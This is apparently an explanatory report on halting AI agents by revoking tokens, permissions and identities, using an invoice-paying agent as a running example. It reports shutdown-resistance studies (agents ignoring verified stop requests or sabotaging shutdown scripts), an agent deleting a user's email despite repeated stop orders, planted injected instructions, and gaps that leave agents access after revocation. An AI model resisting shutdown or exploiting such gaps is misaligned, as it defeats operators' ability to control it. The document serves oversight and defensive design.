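# Stopping AI agents by cutting off their access: token revocation, expiring permissions, and limits by time and place

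## How an agent gets access, and where it can be cut off

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks, such as reading mail, changing records or ordering goods, by calling other computer systems. Most of those systems check who is calling and what the caller may do before they act. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the agent, can therefore halt it by withdrawing its access. A kill switch is a prepared procedure for halting an agent's activity. One that withdraws access works by revocation, which means withdrawing a token, permission or identity before it expires.

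Cutting off an agent's access does not require its cooperation, because the model never acts directly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt machines and AI systems, distinguishes the model from the program around it. When asked to send an email, the model only outputs a request. The program then sends the email, using an account whose password or key it holds. If someone closes the account, the program cannot send the email, whatever the model writes next.

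Suppose a company has an agent that starts reconciling invoices at 1 a.m. every night. It fetches the day's invoices from a mail service, looks for the matching orders in an accounting database, records the result there, and tells a payment service to pay the invoices that match. At 1:10 a.m., someone notices that it is paying the wrong people.

### One request, step by step

The usual rules for this kind of access come from OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program use another on terms somebody has approved. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that people who gave their passwords to outside applications could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. OAuth gives each application its own credentials, so the owner can revoke one set without affecting the rest.

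An agent that calls an outside service acts as an ordinary client application, as South points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, uses OAuth as its primary method of authorising agents.

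Before an agent can pay an invoice for €4,200, its program has to log in. It contacts the issuer, the system that authenticates the agent (checks who or what is making the request) and hands out tokens. OAuth's term for the issuer is authorisation server, and many companies say identity provider. The program sends an identifier, which is not secret, along with evidence based on a secret, such as a password or proof that it holds a private key. The company set these up when it registered the agent.

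The issuer checks the proof and returns an access token, a piece of data that the program shows to services so that they accept its requests. The token grants certain permissions, called the scope in OAuth, and expires after a set time, such as an hour.

When the hour is up, an agent acting for the company itself can log in again with its own credentials. An agent acting for a person may also need a refresh token from the issuer, a longer-lived credential that the program exchanges for new access tokens. For example, if the invoices arrive in the finance manager's mailbox, the manager has to approve the agent's access to it and can't do that while asleep at 1 a.m. The program sends the refresh token only to the issuer, not to the mail service.

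The program sends the payment request and its access token to the payment service. A service is any system that accepts a token and carries out a request, and it can check the token in two ways. A self-contained token carries its permissions under the issuer's signature, which the service can verify by itself. Other tokens are only reference numbers, so the service has to check with the issuer that the number is still valid, which is called a token lookup. The lookup requires an extra exchange of messages, but a service that relies on the signature alone can't detect that the company has withdrawn the token.

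Even when the token is valid, the service still has to decide whether the agent may make this payment. Deciding what an authenticated party may do is called authorisation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication from authorisation because they fail in different ways. For instance, the invoice agent might hold a valid token and have permission to pay known suppliers, but not to add a new one. The service either makes the payment or returns an error, and the program moves on to the next invoice with the same token.

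### Three places to cut

The company can break this sequence at the login, at the permissions or at the tokens, and each cut leaves something working.

Cutting authentication means disabling the agent's login at the issuer, or changing its password or key. The agent then can't get new tokens. It also can't use its refresh tokens if the issuer requires it to log in to use them. One reason Hardt gives for requiring this login is that changing one set of credentials is much faster than revoking a set of refresh tokens.

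The access token that the program already holds still works, though. According to CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), a playbook entry from the US cybersecurity agency, nobody can revoke an access token in Microsoft 365. It works until it expires, by default after one hour. An agent that logged in at 1:00 a.m. and lost its login at 1:10 could keep paying invoices for another 50 minutes. The gap can be far longer with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which offers temporary credentials that last between 15 minutes and 36 hours. The default is 12 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, which would let the same agent continue until 1:00 p.m.

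Cutting authorisation means removing the agent's permissions or adding a rule that denies them. This can work even when the agent's credentials are still valid. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS cannot revoke temporary credentials once it has issued them. But AWS evaluates the permissions behind them at every request, so removing the permissions has the same effect. AWS warns that the change may take a few minutes to apply.

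Removing an agent's permissions leaves its login in place. The agent can go on collecting fresh tokens, and they work wherever the company forgot to remove a permission. If the company blocks only the payment service, the agent could still use the mail service to ask a clerk to pay the invoice by hand. Also, a service that reads permissions from a self-contained token, without looking up the current ones, will apply the old permissions until the token expires.

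Revoking an agent's existing tokens is probably the weakest way to cut off its access if used alone, because the login and permissions remain and the program can ask for another token. An invoice agent with a working login could regain access within seconds. In OAuth, a program whose token is rejected normally goes back to the issuer for a new one. The AWS procedure for revoking sessions has the same weakness. It adds a rule that denies everything to users who took up the role before the revocation, but AWS states that the rule does not apply to anyone who takes it up afterwards.

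An issuer also cannot directly revoke some tokens. After the first login, an application may start its own session and issue a token for it. Microsoft says that its issuer, Entra ID, cannot directly revoke such a token, and that the application has to do so.

The company therefore needs to make all three cuts. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* lists much the same steps for an administrator shutting a user out completely: removing the user's access, stopping the active session and disabling the sign-in.

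### Compared with other ways of stopping an agent

Revocation is one option among several. Perez lists six places where somebody could halt a running agent: the model, the connections to tools and services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. A company that merely uses an agent typically controls the connections and perhaps the program's server. The rest belong to the model provider, the chip maker or regulator, and the data centre or electricity company. In practice the company's choices come down to these:

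| Way of stopping | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to stop | The message reaches the model, and the model complies | The model misses, doubts, postpones or ignores it |
| Killing the process | Control of the machine, and knowledge of every running copy | Something starts the program again, perhaps elsewhere |
| Disconnecting the network | Control of every route out of the machine | The same credentials work from another machine |
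| Revoking access | Services check each request against current permissions | A service does not check, or goes by old information |

Telling an agent to stop does not always work. In February 2026, an agent built on the OpenClaw software began deleting email from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. She had connected it to her own inbox after it had worked for weeks on a test inbox, and had told it to ask before acting. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent lost this instruction during compaction, when the software condenses a long conversation to save room, and that she repeatedly told it to stop. She had to run to the computer hosting it "like I was defusing a bomb", as Goldman reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026).

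That is one anecdote, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested shutdown compliance on a larger scale. It inserted shutdown requests at various points in recorded agent sessions and collected 63,000 responses from seven current models. The models could check each request's signature to confirm that it came from the real operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers, and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, where the worst model, Qwen 3.8 27B, reached 11.7%. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine.

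Without the signature check, Qwen's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from zero to 23.0%. In 77% of the failures across all models, the agent carried on with the task without objecting. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. Qwen stopped for none of them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, so an agent that readily obeys its operator's shutdown requests may obey fake ones just as readily.

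*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives a milder reading of an earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. One model, Grok 4, still avoided shutdown in 67% of runs after a clearer instruction that shutdown came before the task. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced this to 2%. The paper suggests that the results for most of the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. Perez draws the opposite lesson from the same experiment, stressing that some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, and that most resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages.

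Both readings seem compatible with the same practice. A clear, verifiable request to stop usually works and takes almost no effort, so it is worth sending. But operators mostly need to stop an agent when something has already gone wrong, and Yue's agent had lost an instruction that was clear when she gave it.

Killing the process worked for her because the agent ran on one machine that she could reach quickly. The invoice agent more likely runs on a rented server, under a scheduler that may treat a killed job as a crash and restart it. The stop button in an agent's own software may not stop work already under way. Disconnecting a machine from the network isolates only that machine and leaves the agent's tokens valid, so a second copy elsewhere can keep using them. Perez warns that cutting the power can corrupt the logs that would show what the agent did. Revoking access is useful alongside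 all of these methods, since a restarted copy of the agent can do little if it can neither log in nor use its old tokens.

The main advantage of revocation is that other systems enforce it. The payment service rejects the request whether the model is making a mistake, ignoring instructions to stop or under an attacker's influence, and nobody has to find out which. Revocation blocks only new requests and does not reverse payments the service has already made.

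Revocation depends mainly on making every important action pass a check that the operator controls. Surapani and colleagues argue for checking each action when the agent attempts it, which security engineers call complete mediation. Many systems still issue one broad credential at the start and trust whatever follows. If the invoice agent reaches the accounting database with an old shared password that never came from the issuer, disabling its login at the issuer doesn't cut off its access to the database. An agent that works through a web browser in the finance manager's session is harder to deal with because, as South notes, such agents bypass the controls on programs' access and are almost impossible to tell apart from the person. Revocation also doesn't remove access the operator never granted, such as through a password the agent found in somebody's mail.

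A fairly standard remedy for the old database is for the company to put a gateway in front of it, a checkpoint that can refuse agents' requests to services. South describes gateways that accept an agent's modern token and exchange it for the simple key an older system expects. The agent then never needs to hold the database password, provided the company changes the old one and closes every route around the gateway.

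## Giving each agent its own identity and separate controls

A company can stop one agent without cutting off anyone or anything else only if that agent has its own access. If the invoice agent logs in with the finance manager's password, changing the password locks out the manager too, which is the problem OAuth was meant to solve. If the agent shares an account with the payroll software, disabling the account also stops payroll. Someone who notices wrong payments at 1:10 a.m. may hesitate because they can't tell what else they would switch off.

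NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards body, reports that people often let agents use their personal and company credentials. Many developers also run agents on their own computers and accounts, so the agent can do whatever the developer can, and its actions are hard to tell from the developer's. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it.

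Other agents use an API key, a fixed string that a service accepts from anyone who presents it. Surapani and colleagues point out that the service can't tell the intended agent from a hijacked one, and that companies revoke these keys by hand and irregularly.

### Three identities for one agent

Microsoft's token issuer, Entra ID, has a separate type of identity for agents. According to its documentation, every access token has one subject, the identity that receives it, and one audience, the service it is meant for. An agent can get tokens in three ways, each with a different subject, and the invoice agent could easily use all three in one night.

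The agent reads the finance manager's mailbox on the manager's behalf. The manager signs in to the agent, and the agent's program exchanges the manager's token at Entra for one that works only at the mail service. Because the manager is the subject of the new token, disabling the manager's account would stop the agent from reading the mailbox but would also lock the manager out. The company should instead disable the agent identity, so that Entra no longer issues tokens to the agent.

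When nobody is signed in, the agent instructs the payment service under its own identity, which is then the token's subject. Stopping the agent is easy in this case because the company can disable that identity without anyone else losing access.

Some systems accept only user accounts, so an administrator can also give the agent a user account with a mailbox, a calendar and access to chat. The invoice agent might use it to ask clerks about missing orders. This account has a different identifier from the agent identity, and tokens the agent gets through the account name it as their subject. To stop the agent, the company should disable both the account and the agent identity. Microsoft says disabling an agent identity prevents all its sign-ins. That may well cover the linked account, but it is worth testing before an emergency.

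### Where blocking policies fall short

A company can block many agents at once with Conditional Access, the rules Entra uses to decide whether to issue a token. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* gives three ready-made blocking policies (a tenant is one organisation's own directory in Entra). The first blocks agent identities, the second blocks agents' user accounts, and the third stops people from signing in to agents, which also stops agents from acting on those people's behalf.

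An administrator can easily leave an agent with access by mistake, because a policy on agent identities doesn't cover an agent's user account, and neither does a policy on "all users", despite its name. Even if an administrator blocked every agent identity and barred all users from signing in to agents, the invoice agent could still log in to its own mailbox.

API keys are probably the larger gap. Like the old database password, they never came from the issuer, so no Entra policy applies to them. The company has to change the key at the service or block the agent at a gateway.

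Some of the other limits are easy to miss:

- Microsoft's instructions create each blocking policy in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have blocked. An administrator who follows the steps and stops there has blocked nothing.
- Agents from earlier versions of Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry may have ordinary application identities, so a policy on agent identities would presumably miss them.
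- Entra applies the policies when it issues or refreshes a token. A token that the agent already holds keeps working, except at services that support Microsoft's continuous checks.
- The policies don't apply at all if the organisation has turned on security defaults, Microsoft's basic preset protections.

Blocking all agents also has side effects. Microsoft warns that some of its own products may fail, sometimes quietly, or fall back on ordinary application identities. Development teams may also use those identities for the agents they build, which makes the agents harder to tell from other software. A company that uses the tenant-wide block too freely could end up with more agents that the block doesn't reach.

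### Stopping one agent or a whole class

Entra lets an administrator disable a group of related agents, which is a useful middle level between disabling one agent and disabling all of them. Every agent identity comes from a template called a blueprint, which records what kind of agent it is. Microsoft gives the example of a company with separate sales assistants for North America, South America, large customers, small businesses and start-ups. Each assistant has its own identity, but all five come from one blueprint. The administrator can disable the South American assistant alone or all five together.

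Disabling a blueprint blocks its existing agent identities and prevents anyone from creating new ones from it, according to Microsoft's management guide. This is useful if the agents share a fault, such as a bad instruction. If five copies of the invoice agent serve five subsidiaries and one starts paying the wrong people, the company might reasonably stop all five until it knows why.

The blueprint also holds the credentials for its agent identities, which have none of their own. It gets tokens on their behalf and is authorized to impersonate them, so a thief who steals the blueprint's credentials could probably log in as any of its agents. Disabling one agent wouldn't help much. The company would have to replace the credentials or disable the whole blueprint.

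So it matters which agents share a blueprint. Putting the invoice agent under the same blueprint as a harmless report writer would save some administrative work, but if the credentials were stolen, the company would have to stop both.

A blueprint can also pass permissions to its agents. Under one setting, agents automatically inherit any permission an administrator later grants the blueprint for a given service. Microsoft recommends starting with a short, explicit list of permissions instead.

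Companies can also label agents and write policies for the labels. A label such as "can move money" could cover agents from several blueprints, and a policy on it would automatically apply to any agent given the label later. This seems like a good way to prepare for the most urgent kind of shutdown, if somebody keeps the labels accurate. The limits on policies still apply, so the policy would not cover a payment system that accepts an API key.

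### Keeping credentials out of the agent's hands

The gateway in front of the old accounting database keeps the password away from the agent, but the gateway still needs the password itself. The company stores it in a credential vault, which releases secrets only to approved programs and records each release. The company allows only the gateway to fetch this password.

On each request, the gateway checks whether this agent may read orders before fetching the password and querying the database. To stop the agent, the company sets the gateway to refuse its requests. The password can stay the same, so other software that uses the database keeps working.

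A vault alone is weaker because, if it gives the password to the agent's program, the program has a copy that it keeps even after losing access to the vault. The copy may also spread. NIST notes that keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files, documents and logs. To make any copies useless, the company would have to change the password and update everything else that uses it.

The agent's program still needs a credential to prove its identity to the gateway, and it has to get that credential without already having one. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. They propose separating the identity that a program gets when it starts from the authority to act. The starting identity only shows which program is running. The system grants authority for a particular action after checking the user, the rules and the request, so someone who stole the starting identity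 would still have to pass these checks.

A gateway can become a single point of failure, and it is an attractive target because it can use so many credentials. It also doesn't stop an agent from asking a person for a password. NIST warns that agents may do this through elicitation, a Model Context Protocol feature that lets them request more information from a user. Requesting sensitive information this way goes against the protocol's guidance, but a user trying to be helpful might still provide it.

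### Knowing what there is to cut

The company needs an inventory of the agent's credentials, because it can't revoke one it has forgotten. For the invoice agent, the entry would list the agent identity and its blueprint, the user account, the access to the manager's mailbox, the payment permission and the database password in the vault. Each item needs the name of someone who can withdraw it.

Surapani and colleagues would go further and record what the agent can do with this access: which tools it can call, which data can influence it, which other agents it can create, and who is accountable for it. This helps show what the agent can cause indirectly. A list of credentials would show that the invoice agent has a mailbox, but not that clerks make payments when it emails them.

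An inventory taken only from the issuer will be incomplete. Entra's sign-in logs can show which logins came from agents, but an agent using an API key or an employee's password won't appear there as an agent. Surapani and colleagues call unregistered agents "shadow agents". They argue that heavy controls drive people to create more of them, so registering an agent should be easier than working around the rules. Microsoft's warning about teams turning to ordinary application identities is consistent with this argument.

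Every agent should also have an accountable person. In Entra, owners handle an agent's technical administration, while sponsors answer for its purpose and decide whether it should continue. If a sponsor leaves the company, Entra reassigns the role to the sponsor's manager. The role stays filled, but the manager may know nothing about the agent.

### Who holds each control

Suppose the company has set up the invoice agent in this way, with the database behind a gateway. It then has at least seven controls, and none of them is enough alone:

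| Control | Who holds it | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the agent identity | Agent ID Administrator, or the agent's owner or sponsor | New tokens for this agent | Tokens it already holds; access by password or API key |
| Disable the blueprint | Agent ID Administrator | New tokens for all agents of this kind, and the creation of more | Tokens they already hold; access by password or API key |
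| Disable the agent's user account | Whoever manages staff accounts | Logins to its mailbox and chat | Payments, which use the agent identity |
| Block people from signing in to agents | Conditional Access Administrator | Agents acting on people's behalf, across the company | Agents using their own identities or accounts |
| End the finance manager's sessions | Whoever manages staff accounts | Renewal of the tokens the agent holds for the manager | The agent's own login; the manager must log in again |
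| Remove the payment permission | The payment service's administrator | Payments by this agent | Its login, mail and database access |
| Refuse the agent at the gateway | The gateway's administrator | Its use of the accounting database | Anything that doesn't pass through the gateway |

Different people should administer logins, permissions and tokens, mainly so that one mistake or stolen administrator account can't defeat every control. An attacker who takes over the account that manages agent identities could re-enable the invoice agent, but the agent still couldn't pay anyone if the payment service's administrator had removed its permission. Separate controls also help during outages, because the payment service can refuse the agent even if nobody can reach Entra's administration pages.

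The agent must not hold any of these controls. Entra has permissions that let a program create agent identities, and a company could give an agent one of these permissions by mistake. The agent might then create a second identity before anyone disabled the first. NIST warns that agents can exploit vulnerabilities or find abandoned credentials to gain more access, even when their permissions are strictly limited.

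Entra's roles provide part of this separation. An Agent ID Administrator can disable agents, while a Conditional Access Administrator writes the blocking policies. But a Global Administrator, Entra's most powerful role, can normally do both, so the company has to guard that role especially well.

A company also has to check who can reverse a stop. It can prevent Microsoft's Security Copilot from creating agent identities by deleting all the computing capacity it has bought for the product, which turns the product off. People in any of eight administrator roles, including Billing Administrator, can turn it back on by adding capacity. An agent's owner can manage the agent without an administrator role, so the company should find out in advance whether an owner can re-enable an agent that the security team has disabled.

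Having separate administrators for each control makes it slower to cut off all of an agent's access. If it takes ten minutes to reach each of three administrators and someone starts calling them one after another at 1:10 a.m., the agent keeps some access until 1:40. Calling all three at once would reduce the delay to about ten minutes, but then three people have to be on call, and each may assume that another has already stopped the agent. There are also licence fees, because Conditional Access for agents requires a paid version of Entra and, once Microsoft starts enforcing the requirement, a Microsoft Agent 365 licence for each user.

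Separating the controls is probably too much for a small company with one low-risk agent. It could let one person hold all the controls and keep a second administrator account in reserve. The case for separation is much stronger if the agent can move money or delete records.

### Suspending an agent without deleting it

The company still has to decide what to do with an agent it has cut off. Surapani and colleagues use a lifecycle with four states. A registered agent has an entry in the company's records that lists its owner, purpose and permitted tools. An active agent can use its access. A suspended agent has lost its access, perhaps temporarily, and a retired agent has lost it permanently. The company keeps the record in every state.

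Deleting the invoice agent at 1:10 a.m. wouldn't necessarily invalidate a self-contained token any sooner than suspending it would. Deletion could also remove information, such as which permissions the agent had and who approved them, that investigators need to work out which payments came from the agent and whether it had permission to make them. If the alarm turns out to be false, the company can restore a suspended agent without setting up everything again.

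Re-enabling an agent identity in Entra is risky because it restores the agent's access and its ability to get tokens, even if nobody has fixed the problem. Microsoft's guide advises re-enabling the agent after a false alarm. If the agent was compromised, the guide advises either replacing its credentials before re-enabling it or retiring it. The credentials belong to the blueprint, so replacing them may affect every other agent that uses the same blueprint.

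In Entra, marking an agent as compromised raises its risk level to high, which blocks the agent only if the company has already set up a policy to block high-risk agents. An administrator who wants to be sure the agent is blocked should disable it directly.

Surapani and colleagues list many reasons for revoking an agent's access besides an attack, including a finished task, a cancelled workflow, and a change to the agent's instructions or model. They also warn that an agent's powers can grow without a change to its code. If somebody connects the invoice agent to a tool for adding suppliers, it can pay people it couldn't pay before. They recommend that the company approve the agent again, or narrow its permissions, whenever its tools change. The company could update the inventory during the same review, since access to the new tool may have to be cut off separately.

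### What NIST asked, and what it heard

Much of this still has no settled standard. In a February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked for advice on a planned project to demonstrate identity controls for agents. The NCCoE asked what information an agent's identity should contain, and whether that information should be fixed or change with each task. It also asked whether to tie identities to particular hardware, software or organisations, and how to link an agent to the human who authorises it.

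Only one question mentioned revocation, and it was about managing agents' cryptographic keys. The paper did suggest SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across several systems, as a possible way to create, update and revoke agent identities. The project's initial scope covers agents inside companies, where the operator has more control, and excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a NIST talk. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a published summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

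NIST's August post took its topics from these comments and from discussions with people in the field. Besides borrowed credentials and agents on local accounts, it covers long-lived keys, overly broad permissions and too much reliance on human approval. People who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. The post argues that most of these problems are decades old and that existing standards solve part of them. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, and in October it continued the series with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

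NIST ran a separate consultation on the security of AI agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement that basic security principles still apply but need adapting for agents. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank that reviewed the filings, found support for giving agents unique credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Its examples include Okta, which sells identity management, and GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names and proposed a domain-based naming system for agents. Their commercial interest is a reason not to treat the agreement as independent evidence that these products work, though the companies may be right.

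The standards bodies are still discussing the problem. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that it came up repeatedly at IETF 127, a meeting of the organisation that develops OAuth. For now, a company whose agents use several issuers has to learn each one's controls and gaps.

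## Choosing how long permissions last

All of these controls need somebody to use them, but an expiring token stops working at a set time unless someone renews it, even if nobody has noticed a problem. If the invoice agent gets a one-hour token at 1 a.m. and nobody renews it, the agent stops paying people at 2 a.m., even if everyone at the company is asleep.

The invoice agent can renew its access, though, by logging in again every hour, so expiry ends its access only after somebody has disabled the login. If nobody notices the wrong payments, the agent keeps its access all night, just as it would with a token that never expired.

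### Who decides on a renewal

Expiry can stop an agent that nobody is watching only if each renewal requires a fresh decision from outside the agent. Before renewing, the issuer could check, for example, that the scheduler still lists the job as running and that the night's payments add up to a normal amount. For riskier work, it could require a person's approval. The agent's statement that it needs more time shouldn't count, since a faulty or hijacked agent could say the same.

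Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, describes a fairly strict version. Tokens last five minutes by default, and an agent can renew its token before it expires. Renewing never adds permissions, and the system logs every renewal and caps the total. With a maximum of 35 renewals, the invoice agent would get 36 five-minute tokens and stop at 4 a.m. The limit works only if the agent can't log in again and start a new count.

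If the agent acts for a person, the company also needs a way to withdraw the agent's refresh token immediately. *NEBULA* (2026), a specification for refresh tokens, therefore makes them random strings that the issuer has to look up. The issuer also replaces the refresh token at every use. If an old token is used again, somebody has probably copied it, and the issuer can refuse the renewal.

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) compared three protocols that agents use to communicate with each other and found that none of them enforces expiry. A company that uses one has to add the time limit itself, for instance at a gateway.

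### Checking a signature or asking the issuer

The lifetime matters most for self-contained tokens that services accept on the signature alone. In tests of *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, checking a signature took an average of 0.05 milliseconds in one programming language and 0.19 in another. Looking up a token is slower, but it shows at the next request whether the token has been revoked.

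Lookups also put far more load on the issuer. If 1,000 agents each make 10 calls a second and services look up the token every time, the issuer has to answer 10,000 lookups a second. If services store each answer for a minute, that falls to about 17 a second, but a withdrawn token may keep working for up to a minute.

Another option is a revocation list, which services download from time to time. *Capability-Based Multi-Tenant Access Management in Crowdsourced Drone Services* (2025) offers both methods and points out that one download covers many tokens. The list also protects privacy, because the issuer doesn't see which token a service is checking.

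| Method | Cost of a check | If the issuer is down | When a withdrawal takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature only | Well under a millisecond | Current tokens work until they expire | When the token expires |
| Lookup at every request | A message to the issuer and back | The service refuses everyone, or stops checking | At the next request |
| Lookup remembered for a minute | One message a minute for each token | Remembered answers last up to a minute | Within a minute |
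| Downloaded revocation list | A search of the list, plus the downloads | The service relies on its last list | After the next download |

People who build these systems disagree about which method to prefer. *FirecREST v2* (2025) describes software that gives programs access to supercomputers and uses signature checks with very short-lived tokens. It argues that immediate revocation matters less when a token soon expires. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, lean towards lookups. They argue that a token services check entirely offline is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke, and that network access is now so common that the extra delay is usually acceptable.

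For systems that want to avoid a central lookup service, Subramanian and Sengupta suggest three designs:

- Tokens last about five minutes and agents have to refresh them. A refused refresh reveals the revocation.
- Each token refers to the token it came from, and the service checks the whole chain. Withdrawing one token then cuts off everything below it, but the check takes longer as the chain grows.
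- The issuer publishes a cryptographic accumulator, a compact value against which a service can test whether a token is still valid. They warn that the cryptography is complex to manage.

They give no measurements for these designs, so it's hard to say how much delay each would add. But a company can use different methods for different actions. If each of the 1,000 agents reads records ten times a second but makes only one payment a minute, services could check signatures for reads and do a lookup for each payment. That would take only about 17 lookups a second, and withdrawing an agent's permission would stop its next payment.

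### How many calls a token still allows

If the company blocks renewal at a random moment in a token's lifetime, T, the token works for another T/2 on average and T at worst. An agent that makes r calls a second can make r × T/2 more calls on average and r × T at worst. The table gives the results for 10 calls a second and the number of renewals for 1,000 agents that run all day.

| Token lifetime | Further calls, average | Further calls, worst case | Renewals a day, 1,000 agents |
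|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 216,000 | 432,000 | 2,000 |
| 60 minutes | 18,000 | 36,000 | 24,000 |
| 15 minutes | 4,500 | 9,000 | 96,000 |
| 5 minutes | 1,500 | 3,000 | 288,000 |

Halving a token's lifetime halves the number of further calls and doubles the number of renewals. The largest number of renewals in the table, 288,000 a day, is only 3.3 a second, so load on the issuer is probably a weak reason to prefer hour-long tokens.

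The figures rest on several assumptions:

- The agent works at full speed the whole time, and services accept every call until the token expires.
- Every service checks the expiry time at each request, and its clock agrees with the issuer's.
- Each agent has one token. If the invoice agent needs separate tokens for mail, accounting and payments, it renews three times as often.
- The program gets a new token exactly when the old one expires. If it replaces a 60-minute token with 10 minutes left, the agent always has between 10 and 60 minutes of access. The average rises to 35 minutes, or 21,000 calls, and the 1,000 agents make 28,800 renewals a day.
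- The company acts at a random moment. In the invoice case it acts ten minutes after the login, which is worse than average for a one-hour token. With five-minute tokens the agent would lose access by 1:15.

The count also starts only when somebody blocks the renewal. Payments that the agent made before anyone noticed come on top.

For many agents, money is a better measure than calls. If the invoice agent makes one payment of €4,200 a minute, a 60-minute token allows an average of 30 more payments after the alarm, worth €126,000. With a five-minute token, the average is €10,500 and the worst case is €21,000. A company can also calculate a token's lifetime by dividing the amount it could bear to lose after the alarm by the rate at which the agent can lose it.

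### Lifetimes in use

The lifetimes that companies use vary widely, even within AWS, where they range from 15 minutes to 36 hours depending on the kind of request. When a program takes on a role (a named set of permissions), the default is one hour, according to AWS. An administrator can set the maximum for a role anywhere from 1 to 12 hours, according to AWS's *API Operations*. If a program uses one role to take on another, the limit is always one hour.

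A long lifetime is less dangerous at AWS than elsewhere because AWS checks current permissions at every request. Some credentials created by the root user, which has full access to the account, are an exception. AWS says nobody can change the permissions of those credentials afterwards, and recommends not creating them. Microsoft's Entra similarly allows tokens to last up to 28 hours where services support its continuous checks.

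Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, writes that OAuth access tokens usually last 15 to 60 minutes and that short-lived certificates, signed files that programs use to prove their identity, usually last 5 to 15 minutes. Newer proposals for agents tend towards the short end. Both Artis and Subramanian and Sengupta suggest five minutes.

### Counting uses instead of minutes

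A time limit lets a fast agent make more calls than a slow one. South therefore suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, so that the possible damage is predictable even if the revocation arrives late.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compared several ways of ending an agent's access in a simulation. The agent made 100 calls a second, and the company withdrew the agent's permission at the start of a 60-second token's life. The agent then made 6,000 more calls when the token was left to expire, 2,400 when the system periodically rechecked the permission, 500 when a cancellation message took five seconds to arrive, and 50 with a limit of 50 uses.

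These results are mostly arithmetic from the settings, and ten runs of each method gave identical results. The simulation shows that a use limit doesn't depend on the agent's speed, but the 120-fold improvement over the timed token comes from choosing 50 as the limit. Parakhin, who works at Okta, notes that the limit applies to each permission separately, so an agent with permissions at three services could make 150 further calls.

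Small limits on the number of uses mean frequent renewals. An agent making 10 calls a second would use up a 50-use token in five seconds, so 1,000 such agents would need 200 renewals a second, compared with 3.3 for five-minute tokens. Fifty uses are still too many for payments, since 50 payments of €4,200 come to €210,000. The invoice agent would need a much lower limit for payments than for reading records, and preferably a limit on the total amount paid too.

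In *SAGA* (2025), a design for controlling how agents contact each other, a token stops working when its time runs out or the agent has used up its requests, whichever comes first. With a limit of 10 requests and agents on different continents, SAGA's extra steps added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 and 365 seconds. The added time was less than 0.6% of each task's total, mainly because the language models took so long to respond.

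In *SAGA*, the receiving agent issues the token and counts its uses, so there is only one count. A limit on uses is harder to enforce for a self-contained token that several services accept, because each service can count only the requests it receives. The services would have to share a count or send every request through one gateway.

### Permissions that end with the task

An agent often needs a permission for only part of a job. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, tested a system called PORTICO that withdraws such permissions as soon as that part is finished. PORTICO acts as a checkpoint between a coding agent's model and its tools, following rules written before the task begins.

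In one example, the agent has to carry a change from one program file into a second. It starts with access only to the first file and its tests. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO checks the request against the rules and issues a temporary handle, a reference that the agent must use to read or edit the file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the handle and refuses any later attempt to use it.

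The agent can't decide when a permission ends or begins again. PORTICO makes those changes based on trusted events, such as a test it ran itself, a message from the software managing the workflow, or a decision by an authenticated person. If the model merely writes that it has finished, PORTICO logs the text and changes nothing. The invoice agent lacks this kind of check on renewal when its program can collect a new token every hour.

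Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten tasks. PORTICO then refused all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other version allowed them. In another six cases, a model received a planted instruction to reuse an old handle to write a file, change the project's version history or send data over the network. PORTICO blocked all six actions, which the other version carried out.

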